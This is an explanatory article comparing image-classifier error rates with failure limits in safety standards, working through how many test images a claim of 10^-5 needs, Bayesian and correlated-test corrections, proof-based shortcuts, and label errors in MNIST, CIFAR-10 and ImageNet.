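# Image classifiers and safety-level error targets: the evidence on reaching 10^-5 or lower

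## What an error rate of 10^-5 means for an image classifier

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list. The best ones are deep neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical settings that a training procedure adjusts using example images, rather than on rules written by a programmer. Developers have begun to use these networks in self-driving cars and medical diagnosis, where a wrong answer can injure someone. Standards in safety-critical industries limit how often equipment may fail, and those limits are far below the error rates of neural networks on ordinary tests. An error rate of 10^-5, or one in 100,000, is a useful marker for this gap. Whether a classifier errs that rarely is a separate question from whether anyone could show that it does.

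### Images, labels and errors

An image classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers. A colour image of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels has three values per pixel, each between 0 and 255, or a little over four million numbers. The classifier computes a score for every category on its list and labels the image with the highest-scoring category. ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs often used to compare classifiers, has a standard list of 1,000 categories, many of them dog breeds.

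Researchers measure error on ImageNet in two ways. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the highest-scoring category is wrong. Top-5 error is the share for which the correct category is not among the five highest-scoring ones. Top-5 error is fair for photographs that contain several objects, but it understates how often a classifier would be wrong in a control system, since a braking controller can act on only one label.

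A classifier's error rate is the share of a given set of images that it labels wrongly. A low error rate on the images used to train the network proves little, because a large network can memorise them. Developers therefore hold some images back as a test set and report the error rate on those. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, points out that the test set almost always comes from the same pool as the training images, while a system in use will encounter situations that differ from both. Safety depends on the error rate in operation, which is the probability that the classifier mislabels an image picked at random from real use. Some papers write this as pmi, the probability of misclassification per input.

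A classifier's error rate in use has to be estimated from a sample, because nobody can test it on every image it could receive. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, define a model's true accuracy as its average accuracy over all of those images, and they cite 10^400 as a very conservative lower bound on the number of different 1,200-by-1,200 images a camera could take.

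Image classification became the usual test case for reliability claims mostly because the task is well defined, mistakes are easy to count, and public test sets let other groups repeat a measurement. The test case is also favorable to AI. Lohn calls ImageNet performance one of AI's most lauded successes, so a shortfall there is hard to blame on lack of effort.

### The levels in the safety standards

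IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC) general standard for electrical and programmable safety systems, and it applies to individual safety functions. IEC's (2004) guide to the standard gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When someone lifts the cover, a circuit switches off the motor and applies a brake, so the blade stops within a second. A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade from 1 to 4 for such a function, with SIL 4 the strictest, and each grade has a range of tolerable failure rates.

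The bands are defined by the average probability of failure on demand for functions that act rarely, and by the frequency of dangerous failures per hour for functions that act often or all the time. Papers on classifiers tend to print only the upper limit of each band. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, course material from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives both limits, and the IEC columns below use her figures. The automotive and aviation columns use Lohn's figures, which he describes as approximate.

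| Upper limit per hour | IEC 61508, high demand or continuous (per hour) | IEC 61508, low demand (per demand) | Automotive (ISO 26262) | Aviation (DO-178C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-9 | – | – | – | A |
| 10^-8 | SIL 4: 10^-9 to 10^-8 | SIL 4: 10^-5 to 10^-4 | D | – |
| 10^-7 | SIL 3: 10^-8 to 10^-7 | SIL 3: 10^-4 to 10^-3 | B and C | B |
| 10^-6 | SIL 2: 10^-7 to 10^-6 | SIL 2: 10^-3 to 10^-2 | A | – |
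| 10^-5 | SIL 1: 10^-6 to 10^-5 | SIL 1: 10^-2 to 10^-1 | – | C |
| 10^-3 | – | – | – | D |

The strictest level is D in the automotive standard and A in aviation. The chipmaker Texas Instruments (2020) reproduces the ISO 26262 values as 10 failures per billion hours for level D and 100 for levels C and B. These match Lohn's figures, but Texas Instruments gives no figure for level A. The ISO values cover only random hardware faults, such as a resistor burning out. Aviation's strictest figure is 10^-9 per hour for each failure condition that could cause a fatal accident. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives it by dividing a rate of less than one accident in 10 million hours, for all systems together, by about 100, the assumed number of such conditions.

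In the IEC columns, 10^-5 is the strictest limit of SIL 4 when failures are counted per demand, and the loosest limit of SIL 1 when they are counted per hour. A function that fails more often than 10^-5 per hour has no level. Lundteigen notes that engineers assume anything below 10^-5 per demand to be unrealistic and go back to redesign, and that some industries exclude SIL 4 altogether, although railway signalling relies on it. The two scales are offset because they are set to give the same result when a demand arrives once in 10,000 hours, or roughly once a year, as an engineer's blog at Analog Devices explains.

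### From errors per image to failures per hour

A classifier with one error in 100,000 images is at the edge of SIL 4 only by analogy, and the analogy is rather misleading because it treats each image as a demand. Low-demand mode covers functions that act only on demand and at most once a year, according to Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026). An emergency shutdown system in a chemical plant may go years without being needed, but a camera that delivers ten images a second reaches the yearly limit in a tenth of a second. The camera is more like the IEC's own examples of continuous control, which Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* reprints: the speed control of machinery, the burner control of a furnace, and fly-by-wire flight surfaces.

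A single demand can span several images. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road and the camera takes twenty pictures of her before the car must brake. The pedestrian is one demand on the braking function. One wrong label among the twenty may do no harm, but twenty in a row amount to a single failure. Errors will tend to occur together because successive pictures of the same person are so alike.

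With that warning, the conversion is short. A camera that takes r images a second produces 3,600r images an hour, so a classifier with error rate p makes

errors per hour = 3,600 × r × p.

At ten images a second and p = 10^-5, the formula gives 36,000 × 10^-5 = 0.36 errors an hour, or about one every two hours and 47 minutes. It can also be used to calculate the error rate per image that an hourly limit would require if every wrong label counted as a failure. The weakest aviation limit in the table, 10^-3 per hour, would require about 2.8 × 10^-8 per image. The loosest limit of SIL 1 would require 2.8 × 10^-10, and SIL 4 or automotive level D would require 2.8 × 10^-13. Processing fewer images reduces the hourly error rate only in proportion, so on this assumption a classifier with p = 10^-5 would have to process just one image an hour to meet the SIL 1 limit.

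### Lohn's reliability argument

Lohn used this comparison in 2020 to argue that people who worry about how to test neural networks for critical use are tackling the problems in the wrong order. At the time, the leading ImageNet classifiers scored in the upper 80s (percent) for top-1 accuracy and the upper 90s for top-5. He put their failure rates above 10^-2 per use, which corresponds to SIL 1, the lowest level on the low-demand scale. That rating holds only for top-5 error, because a top-1 accuracy in the upper 80s means more than one wrong label in ten, which is outside the SIL 1 band.

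Lohn calculates that, to reach even the minimum safety level, the classifiers would need more than ten hours between images on top-5 error and more than 100 hours on top-1 error. Those intervals match the aviation limit of 10^-3 per hour; SIL 1 would require intervals a hundred times longer. At ten images a second, the same aviation limit requires an accuracy of 0.99999997, and the lowest automotive level is a thousand times stricter. He therefore concludes that AI faces a "reliability challenge" before it faces a testing one. A few hundred test images are enough to expose a system that fails once in a hundred images, and elaborate methods of proof become necessary only for classifiers that fail far less often.

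Four years later, Goldman and Tsotsos still put the best top-5 accuracy at about 99 percent, or an error rate of about 0.01. That is a thousand times 10^-5 and some 360,000 times the rate that Lohn's weakest aviation level would require.

Lohn considers the objection that classifiers already outperform people on ImageNet, and people drive cars and fly aircraft. He grants that one error in a million may be an unfair goal for a set of objects as diverse as ImageNet's. But he argues that critical systems have developed around human fallibility for a century, with procedures that catch human mistakes, and he sees no near-term way to license a network as one licenses a pilot. He adds that differences among human operators give some protection against the whole fleet failing in the same way, a protection that copies of one network lack.

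ImageNet's diversity matters more than Lohn allows, though. A safety function might only need to tell a person from an empty road, and a classifier's error rate on 1,000 categories does not determine its error rate on two. His comparison establishes that well-known classifiers fall short by orders of magnitude on a broad task, but not what their error rates would be on a narrower one.

The first of Lohn's two qualifications is that some standards avoid failure rates for software. He quotes MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's system safety standard, in which the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine, and DO-178C, the aviation software guidance, which has a similar warning. Van Eikema Hommes (2016), in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, a report for the US road safety regulator, observes that severity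 alone can serve as the risk measure for software, as it does in DO-178C. Even for whole aircraft systems, numerical values supplement engineering judgment in *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. The aviation letters in the table therefore do not set error rates that a programmer must demonstrate.

*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) gives a reason to think that comparing a classifier's error rate with a safety target makes sense. Braband works at Siemens Mobility and Schäbe at the certification company TÜV Rheinland. They argue that conventional software does the same thing every time, so its faults are systematic and engineers control them through careful development. A learned model's errors can be predicted only statistically, so they argue that an assessor should count them toward the allowed rate of random dangerous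 failures. On that view, a failure rate suits a classifier better than it suits conventional software.

A classifier could hardly claim a SIL under the current text of IEC 61508, so for now the levels serve as a benchmark. Lundteigen states that the 2010 edition does not permit AI. Braband and Schäbe read the relevant entry more narrowly, as a rule against AI that corrects faults or reconfigures a system while it runs. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) describes ways AI might be used in safety functions, and Lundteigen reports that work is under way to make it a formal standard.

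Lohn's second qualification is that a level applies to a whole function, not to each part. Under IEC's guide, the function includes everything from the sensor through the control logic to the final actuator, as well as any critical action by a human operator. A system can be more reliable than its parts if they are properly independent, so a classifier need not reach the function's target alone. However, the classifier's target can also be stricter than the function's, because the function's failure limit has to be shared among its parts. In a worked example, Braband and Schäbe take SIL 1's limit of 0.1 failures per demand and allocate half to the hardware, leaving 0.05 for the algorithm.

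### Wrong labels, dangerous failures and proof

The conversions so far count every wrong label as a failure, but the targets in the standards apply only to dangerous failures, and most wrong labels are probably not dangerous. A car that mistakes one breed of dog for another will still brake, but it may not brake if it mistakes a child for a shadow. Goldman and Tsotsos accept that many misclassifications would not be catastrophic and that other subsystems might catch them, and they suggest weighting each error by its likelihood and consequences. Braband and Schäbe go further and argue that counting classification errors is not enough, though they admit that the weights may be hard to find for data as complex as images.

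The correction adds one factor to the formula, the share d of wrong labels that lead to a dangerous failure. The number of dangerous failures per hour is then 3,600 × r × p × d. If p = 10^-5 and only one wrong label in 1,000 is dangerous, the camera from before has 3.6 × 10^-4 dangerous failures per hour, still 36 times the loosest limit of SIL 1. To get under that limit, fewer than one wrong label in 36,000 could be dangerous. This may well be true for some systems, but it needs separate evidence, because d can't be estimated from a test set that records only whether labels are right or wrong.

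A classifier's error rate in use is separate from the evidence for that rate. If the rate is 10^-5, a test on 10,000 representative images will most likely find no errors, but a classifier with five times that rate would also pass more often than not. Braband and Schäbe include this uncertainty in their budget. They allow the algorithm 0.05 and assign half of it to misclassifications and half to the chance that the estimates behind the calculation are wrong.

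They also consider relying on the system's service record instead. They cite a minimum of 3 × 10^6 failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 3 × 10^8 for SIL 4, and remark that such totals are hard to accumulate in practice. One device running continuously would need about 340 years to reach the SIL 1 minimum. A thousand identical devices working in similar environments would need four months for SIL 1 and 34 years for SIL 4.

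## How many test images a claim of 10^-5 needs

Testing a classifier on labelled images is quicker than building up a service record, because testers don't have to wait for the images to appear in operation. A short calculation gives the smallest test that could support a claim of 10^-5, assuming the test images are independent random draws from real use and every label is correct. Real test sets tend not to meet either condition, so the numbers below are minimums.

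### The zero-failure rule

A classifier with error rate p labels one random image correctly with probability 1 − p, and labels n independent images all correctly with probability (1 − p)^n. If a developer runs n images and sees no error, high error rates become implausible, because a classifier with a high rate would almost certainly have slipped at least once. The upper confidence bound is the rate at which an error-free run would have had only some small probability α:

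(1 − p)^n = α.

Solving (1 − p)^n = α for n gives n = ln α / ln(1 − p), which for small p is almost exactly ln(1/α)/p. At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is about 3, so an error-free test on n images supports an upper bound of about 3/n on the error rate. A bound of 10^-5 therefore requires about 300,000 images without an error (exactly 299,572) at 95% confidence, and about 460,000 at 99%.

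The best-known test sets are too small to support a claim of 10^-5. A perfect score on 10,000 images supports an error rate no lower than 3 × 10^-4, and one on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would support 6 × 10^-5. Classifiers are also far from a perfect score on ImageNet, since even a top-5 accuracy of 99% means 500 errors.

A developer may instead decide in advance to tolerate a few errors. With one error allowed, a classifier passes the test with probability (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1), and setting this to 0.05 at p = 10^-5 raises the requirement to about 474,000 images. The table shows how many images are needed for the same target when more errors are allowed. Its last two columns show how often a classifier better than the target would pass the 95% test.

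| Errors allowed | Images, 95% confidence | Images, 99% confidence | Passes if true rate is 5 × 10^-6 | Passes if true rate is 10^-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 461,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 474,000 | 664,000 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 630,000 | 841,000 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 1,051,000 | 1,311,000 | 57% | over 99% |

The developer has to fix the number of errors allowed before the test starts. Suppose the developer plans to pass the classifier if it makes no errors on 300,000 images, sees one error, and extends the test to 474,000 images as if one error had been allowed all along. A classifier with a true error rate of exactly 10^-5 can now pass under either rule, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, describe a classical confidence interval as a guarantee for one sample size declared beforehand. Their method uses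 intervals that stay valid whenever the tester stops, but it requires somewhat more samples.

### Good classifiers that fail the test

The zero-failure test has fairly low power near the target, meaning that it often fails classifiers that meet it. A classifier with half the permitted error rate passes the 300,000-image test only about 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate passes about 74% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, a classifier needs a true error rate of about 3.5 × 10^-7, roughly 28 times lower than the claimed rate. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that the classifier misses the target.

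Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, distinguish the producer's risk, that a test rejects a good system, from the consumer's risk, that it accepts a bad one. Their test runs until a chosen number of failures has occurred and accepts the system if that takes long enough. They set the producer's risk at 5% and consider a bad system that fails ten times as often as a good one. A test that stops at the first failure accepts the bad system about half the time. Stopping at the second failure cuts this to about one time in ten, and stopping at the third to about one in fifty. A test that accepts a classifier only if it makes no errors can keep the consumer's risk low only by rejecting many good classifiers.

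### Why testing alone runs out

Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, considered a much stricter target than 10^-5 per image. They discuss flight software that may fail with a probability of at most 10^-9 in a ten-hour mission. At ten inputs a second, this allows an error rate of 2.78 × 10^-15 per input. The mean time to failure is then about 10^10 hours, so the first failure would take 1.14 million years on average to appear when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies in parallel.

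Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by Bayesian statistics, in which a tester starts with a degree of belief about the failure rate and updates it as results come in. They first take an observer with no particular belief, for whom every failure rate is equally plausible. After a failure-free period t0, this observer's probability of a further failure-free period t is

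t0 / (t0 + t).

Setting t equal to t0 gives one half, so an observer who has watched a system run for 1,000 hours without failure has only even odds of seeing another 1,000 failure-free hours. The same formula works for images. After 300,000 error-free images, the odds are even that the next 300,000 will contain a mistake. A camera taking ten images a second takes 300,000 in a little over eight hours.

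Repairing each fault as it appears and continuing to test doesn't help much either. Littlewood and Strigini give test data from a command and control system in which the estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units between the 40th and the 130th failure. This 3.6-fold improvement took almost twelve times as much total testing, because testing tends to find the frequent faults first and leave the rare ones. A repair may also introduce a new fault. This problem is probably worse for a neural network, since retraining on a misclassified image can change the network's answers to other images, so the count of error-free images has to restart from zero.

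These arguments do not rule out a claim of 10^-5 per image. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that requirements of less than 10^-9 per hour directly prompted their earlier work. Butler and Finelli call anything above 10^-3 failures per hour "low reliability", and the camera described earlier would far exceed that rate, with 0.36 errors an hour at p = 10^-5. Butler and Finelli also make an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested much faster than they operate. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, demonstrating 10^-9 for a ten-hour mission would take 1.3 years. Classifier tests can be sped up in a similar way, since a developer can run stored images through many processors at once.

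Labelling is harder to speed up. Butler and Finelli point out that someone or something must judge whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing the answer. If a person could label one image a second, 300,000 images would take 83 hours, or about two working weeks. The loosest hourly limit of SIL 1 corresponds to 2.8 × 10^-10 per image if every wrong label counts as a failure. A zero-failure test at that level needs about 11 billion images, which would take the same person 340 years to label without a break. The infeasibility arguments therefore apply fully to a camera that must meet an hourly limit, but testing a claim of 10^-5 per image alone is laborious but possible.

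Official guidance has been cautious even about less extreme figures. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which an assessor could never assume a failure probability lower than 10^-4 per demand for safety-critical software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software, although another part of the standard says that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

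### What prior evidence can add

If tests alone can't support a claim, an assessor might add what was known before testing began. Littlewood and Strigini calculate how strong this knowledge would have to be. In one of their examples, an observer wants to conclude after only 1,000 failure-free hours that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours. The observer must already have given the system a 45.8% chance of this before the test, and the 1,000 hours add the other 4.2 percentage points.

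The Bayesian approach requires the assessor to give a probability curve over every possible failure rate, and few people can justify a complete one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains a less demanding method, conservative Bayesian inference, with an assessor who commits to a single statement, such as "I am 70% sure that the error rate is no higher than 10^-6". Many curves are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim after testing, so the assessor never gets more confidence than the statement supports.

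In symbols, let b be the rate to be claimed, ε a stricter rate that the developers aimed for, and θ the assessor's confidence before testing that they achieved it. The worst case puts all of the favourable belief exactly at ε and all of the rest just above b. After n independent error-free images, confidence in the claim is then

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

With b = 10^-5 and ε = 10^-6, the formula gives the following requirements for 95% confidence.

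| Confidence before testing that p ≤ 10^-6 | Error-free images needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 571,000 |
| 50% | 327,000 |
| 70% | 233,000 |
| 90% | 83,000 |
| 95% | 0 |

The 95% here is a degree of belief, whereas the 95% in the zero-failure rule describes how the test behaves over many repetitions, so the two requirements aren't strictly comparable. Still, the table shows how much a claim depends on the prior. An assessor who is 50% sure needs no fewer images than the 300,000 of the simple rule. One who is 90% sure needs nearly three quarters fewer, but had most of the final confidence before testing. Prior belief about 10^-5 itself doesn't help under this method. If ε equals b, the good and the bad explanation predict the test results equally well, so the assessor's confidence stays at θ for any number of images.

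One possible source of 90% confidence in an error rate of one per million images is the record of the development process. If a process has met its target in all n previous cases, Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer who began in ignorance should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten successes. The method is sound, but most of the evidence it needs is missing for image classifiers. Each earlier success would itself have to be demonstrated, and a zero-failure test for 10^-6 takes three million images. The new classifier would also have to be similar to the earlier ones in the ways that matter, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity even for ordinary software. ImageNet classifiers make far more than one error per million images, so the field's general record is evidence against a strong prior.

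### When the test images are not independent

Successive video frames violate the independence assumption. Salako and Zhao explain more generally that the inputs on which a program fails often lie close together, so a system whose inputs change gradually will enter such a region and stay there for a while.

They model this with two numbers, the overall error rate x and the probability λ that an error is followed by another error. If λ equals x, the results are independent, and if λ is larger, errors come in clusters. With λ = 0.95, errors come in runs of 20 frames on average. Runs then begin about one twentieth as often as single errors would at the same overall rate, so an error-free test must be twenty times longer to rule that rate out, which means six million frames instead of 300,000 images. The developer could keep only one frame from each scene, which restores independence if the scenes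 are unrelated. But a recording of 300,000 frames with 20 to a scene then yields only 15,000 test images, and an error-free result on these supports a claim of 2 × 10^-4.

A developer who uses the test set to choose between classifiers creates a different kind of dependence, between the images and the classifier. A classifier with a true error rate of 10^-5 has a 5% chance of passing the zero-failure test by luck. If a developer tries 20 such classifiers on the same images and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Networks trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes, so the real figure would be lower, though still above 5%. For a fixed list of 20 candidates, the developer can restore the guarantee by dividing α by 20, which raises the requirement to about 599,000 images. No such simple correction exists for a developer who keeps adjusting a network,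 or a threshold for refusing doubtful images, after looking at its test errors. The safe course is to test the final version on images that played no part in those choices.

Even a suspicion that test results are correlated can greatly affect how much confidence an assessor should draw from them. Salako and Zhao extend conservative Bayesian inference to an assessor who gives some small probability to positive correlation. In their first example, the assessor is 75% sure before testing that a system's failure probability is at most 10^-5 per demand, and wants to claim that it is at most 10^-4. As failure-free tests accumulate, confidence in the claim rises, peaks, and then falls.

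The fall occurs because even a good system, if it has a small but real failure rate, is unlikely to get through a very long run without failing. If the test can't expose failures, perhaps because all the test cases are easy or the procedure for checking answers misses mistakes, a clean run is just as likely after a million tests as after ten. A longer clean run therefore favours the explanation that the test can't expose failures over the explanation that the system rarely fails.

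For the claim of 10^-5, again with 70% prior confidence in 10^-6 but now with a 1% suspicion of positive correlation, their formula gives a confidence that peaks at about 97% after some 550,000 error-free images. Confidence then falls to 96% after one million, 90% after two million and 32% after five million. Salako and Zhao report an equally sharp effect on the bound. After 100,000 failure-free tests, the 99% bound is 4.7 × 10^-5 if the assessor assumes independence, but a prior probability of just 0.35% for positive correlation raises it to 0.1, more than two thousand times higher. In the companion paper *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), they call assessments that assume independence potentially "extremely optimistic".

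These are worst-case figures, not a forecast of what a reasonable assessor would believe after five million correct answers. The decline in confidence depends on the assessor having no grounds to dismiss perfect correlation. A developer can supply such grounds, for example by showing that the test set contains hard images, or by planting deliberate mistakes to see if the checking procedure catches them. A few isolated errors during the test would also provide grounds, because they show that the test can expose errors. Salako and Zhao find that confidence can then climb towards certainty, but only after a great many more successes.

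Confidence also never falls if the system may have no faults, because an endless run without failures is as likely with a perfect system as with a blind test. Salako and Zhao accept that a simple nuclear protection system may have no faults, but they rule this out for self-driving car software, which relies on machine learning. The same applies to an image classifier, which also relies on machine learning.

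### Replacing test images with proof

Ray and Thakkar offer a way to cut the number of tests without relying on belief. They start from the zero-failure rule and a target of 10^-9, for which sampling alone takes about 3 × 10^9 program runs at 95% confidence. Suppose a tester can prove that the program behaves correctly on all inputs except a remainder, into which an input falls with probability w. Only the remainder then needs testing, and its failure rate can be as high as 10^-9/w without exceeding the target, so about 3w/10^-9 runs are enough. That is three million runs if w is 10^-3 and three thousand if w is 10^-6.

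Ray and Thakkar illustrate the idea with a small safety monitor that can fail only when its input is 50 or more. Under the assumed pattern of use, 99.43% of inputs are below 50, and an automated solver can prove in one query that the monitor is safe on all of them, so sampling can concentrate on the other 0.57%. The figures for 10^-9 are calculated rather than experimental, but Ray and Thakkar did test their tool on 126 small public benchmark programs and obtained an exact failure rate for 59.

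A proof covering 99.9% of the images a classifier receives in use would reduce the test for 10^-5 from 300,000 images to 300 images from the uncovered 0.1%. The arithmetic allows this, and Ray and Thakkar stress that most of the restrictions in their work come from the current tool, not the underlying theorem.

Image classifiers, however, have trouble meeting those restrictions. The tool handles programs on bounded integers whose input values vary independently, with known probabilities. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are closely related, and nobody knows the probability distribution of the images a car will encounter. The tool also checks only a program's output, but whether "pedestrian" is a correct label depends on what was in front of the camera. A proof would need a formal description of which grids of pixels show a pedestrian, and developers train networks on examples because they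 can't write one down. Littlewood and Strigini made the general point in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, which may not match the real world.

Ray and Thakkar did not test any neural networks. Existing proofs about classifiers mostly cover small changes to individual images, which is far less than 99.9% of everything a camera will see. The reduction in test images therefore does not yet apply to image classifiers, and a developer who wants to claim 10^-5 from testing still needs the 300,000 images.

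## Error rates on standard test sets and mistakes in their labels

A test on 300,000 images can support a claim of 10^-5 only if the labels are correct. Nearly all published error rates come from smaller public test sets, and researchers who rechecked the best-known sets found mistakes in the labels. These mistakes matter a great deal for a classifier that gets one image in a thousand wrong, though hardly at all for one that gets one in five wrong.

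### Scores on four public test sets

MNIST dates from the late 1990s and contains 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten categories, such as cat and frog. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) is the closest of the four to a safety task. ImageNet is the broadest, and researchers use its 50,000 validation images because its official test labels are not public. The last column of the table gives the distance to 10^-5 in powers of ten, so 2.0 means an error rate 100 times the target.

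| Test set | Classes | Test images | Earlier error rate | Error rate reported in 2025–2026 | Powers of ten above 10^-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 10,000 | 0.18% (2020) | 0.09% | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.5% (DINOv2) | 0.4% (DINOv3) | 2.6 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 12,630 | – | 1.1% (DINOv3, smaller version) | 3.0 |
| ImageNet, trained classifier | 1,000 | 50,000 | 43.6% (AlexNet, 2012) | 8.6% (EVA-02) | 3.9 |
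| ImageNet, multimodal model | 1,000 | 50,000 | – | 22.4% (GPT-5.4) | 4.3 |

An ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are combined, holds the record for accuracy on MNIST. *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset* (2026) gives its accuracy as 99.91%, or nine errors in 10,000 images, and *Bayesian perspectives for quantum states and application to ab initio quantum chemistry* (2025) cites the same figure. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 0.04% to 0.17%, so its lower end is about 40 times the 10^-5 target.

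The CIFAR-10 figure comes from *DINOv3* (2025), which describes a general-purpose vision network. Its developers left the network unchanged and trained only a simple final layer to sort the images. The GTSRB figure comes from *Task Matrices* (2025), a study of how to transfer training between networks rather than an attempt at a record. The network that produced it had an error rate of 0.5% on MNIST, more than five times that of the specialised ensemble, so a classifier built for traffic signs may well have an error rate below 1.1%.

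Both ImageNet figures are from Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They relabelled the whole validation set and accepted any valid label. They also merged duplicate categories such as "laptop" and "notebook computer", and left out 1,886 images that show nothing from ImageNet's list of categories. Their scores are therefore not standard top-1 results, though the new labels made almost no difference to EVA-02's score.

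GPT-5.4 is a multimodal model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, so it can be used as a classifier by giving it an image and asking for a category. Volkov and colleagues also tested two open models, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, whose error rates were 23.0% and 25.1%. All three models made more than twice as many errors as EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet's categories.

Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, found that multimodal models' scores depend heavily on how the tester puts the question. LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, got 43.4% of images right when it had to choose from a list of 1,000 names and any answer off the list counted as wrong. It got 62.0% right when it named the object freely and software matched its answer to the nearest category. Even the order of the images affected accuracy, so an error rate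 for a multimodal model applies only to the exact procedure used to test it.

### Why the downward trend cannot be extended

Error has fallen most on ImageNet. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) lists top-1 accuracies for about 30 classifiers. The error rate fell from 43.6% for AlexNet in 2012 to 11.6% for Noisy Student, the best single network on the list. If error kept falling by the same factor every eight years, it would take about 57 more years to reach 10^-5.

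Progress has since slowed. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, cite a network with a top-1 error rate of 9.0%. Four years later, the best of the ten models that Volkov and colleagues tested had an error rate of 8.7% on the original labels, under slightly more lenient scoring. The record error rate on MNIST was 0.18% in 2020, according to *Random errors are not necessarily politically neutral*, a paper on counting Australian ballot papers. It has since halved, but this took only nine more correct digits.

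A slower fall in the measured error rate could mean that classifiers are approaching the limit of their ability, or that the labels are barely accurate enough to measure further improvement. The measured error rate is how often a classifier disagrees with the labels. When classifiers are poor, nearly all disagreements are classifier errors. As classifiers improve, a growing share comes from wrong labels, and a classifier can then raise its score by learning the habits of the people who labelled the images.

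Beyer and colleagues found signs of this on ImageNet. They collected new labels for the validation set and compared each classifier's score on the old and new labels. A one-point gain on the old labels went with a gain of 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the classifiers, but only 0.51 points among the stronger half.

ImageNet's pictures of desktop computers show how a classifier can score higher without recognising objects any better. Most of these pictures also contain a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, which are all ImageNet categories. Picking one of the valid objects at random would match the original label about 30% of the time, but the Noisy Student classifier matched it 71% of the time. It had apparently learned which object the original labelling procedure tended to select.

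A fitted curve therefore can't predict error rates below the level of label noise. The measured rate will level off if classifiers stop imitating wrong labels, though the true rate may still be falling, and will keep falling if they continue to imitate them, though the true rate does not. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the measured rate is already about as low as the share of doubtful labels.

### How researchers found the wrong labels

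Checking every label in a large test set by hand takes a lot of work, so Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used classifiers to choose which labels to check. For each image, they used a network that had not trained on it to assign a probability to every category. From these probabilities they estimated how often images of one category carry the label of another, and therefore the total number of suspect labels. They then flagged that many images, starting with those where another category's probability most exceeded that of the given label. *Confident Learning* (2019) had already used this method, called confident learning, to find obvious mistakes in MNIST's training labels.

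Five crowd workers then judged each flagged image. They saw the given label and the network's suggestion, and said whether the image showed one, the other, both or neither. The researchers counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five supported it. On MNIST, 15 of 100 flagged images had wrong labels, which is 0.15% of the full test set. The figures were 54 of 275 (0.54%) on CIFAR-10 and 2,916 of 5,440 (5.83%) on ImageNet.

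These figures are minimums, because the workers saw only flagged images. To estimate what the method had missed, experts reviewed 1,000 random unflagged ImageNet images and found a problem with 16% of them. The researchers therefore estimated that the true figure for ImageNet was nearer 20%. However, more than half of the problems in the unflagged images were mild, meaning that the given label was right but another label was too.

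Beyer and colleagues relabelled nearly the whole validation set. They started with 19 classifiers to propose labels and narrowed them to six, whose proposals included 97% of the labels that experts had chosen on a trial set. They kept the original label without review if all the classifiers agreed with it, which left 24,889 images for people to judge. Five crowd workers judged each proposed label, and a statistical model combined their answers, giving more weight to reliable workers. When scored against the new labels, the original labels got 90.0%, slightly worse than Noisy Student. Half of the images never went to a human judge, so any mistake that all the classifiers shared with the original label remained.

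Volkov and colleagues' relabelling is the most thorough so far. They trained seven annotators, assigned them groups of related categories, and revised the guidelines whenever they met a hard case, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun. They found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong. One photograph labelled as a Saharan horned viper shows a sidewinder, an American snake that non-experts can barely tell apart from the viper. The annotators identified the snake by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

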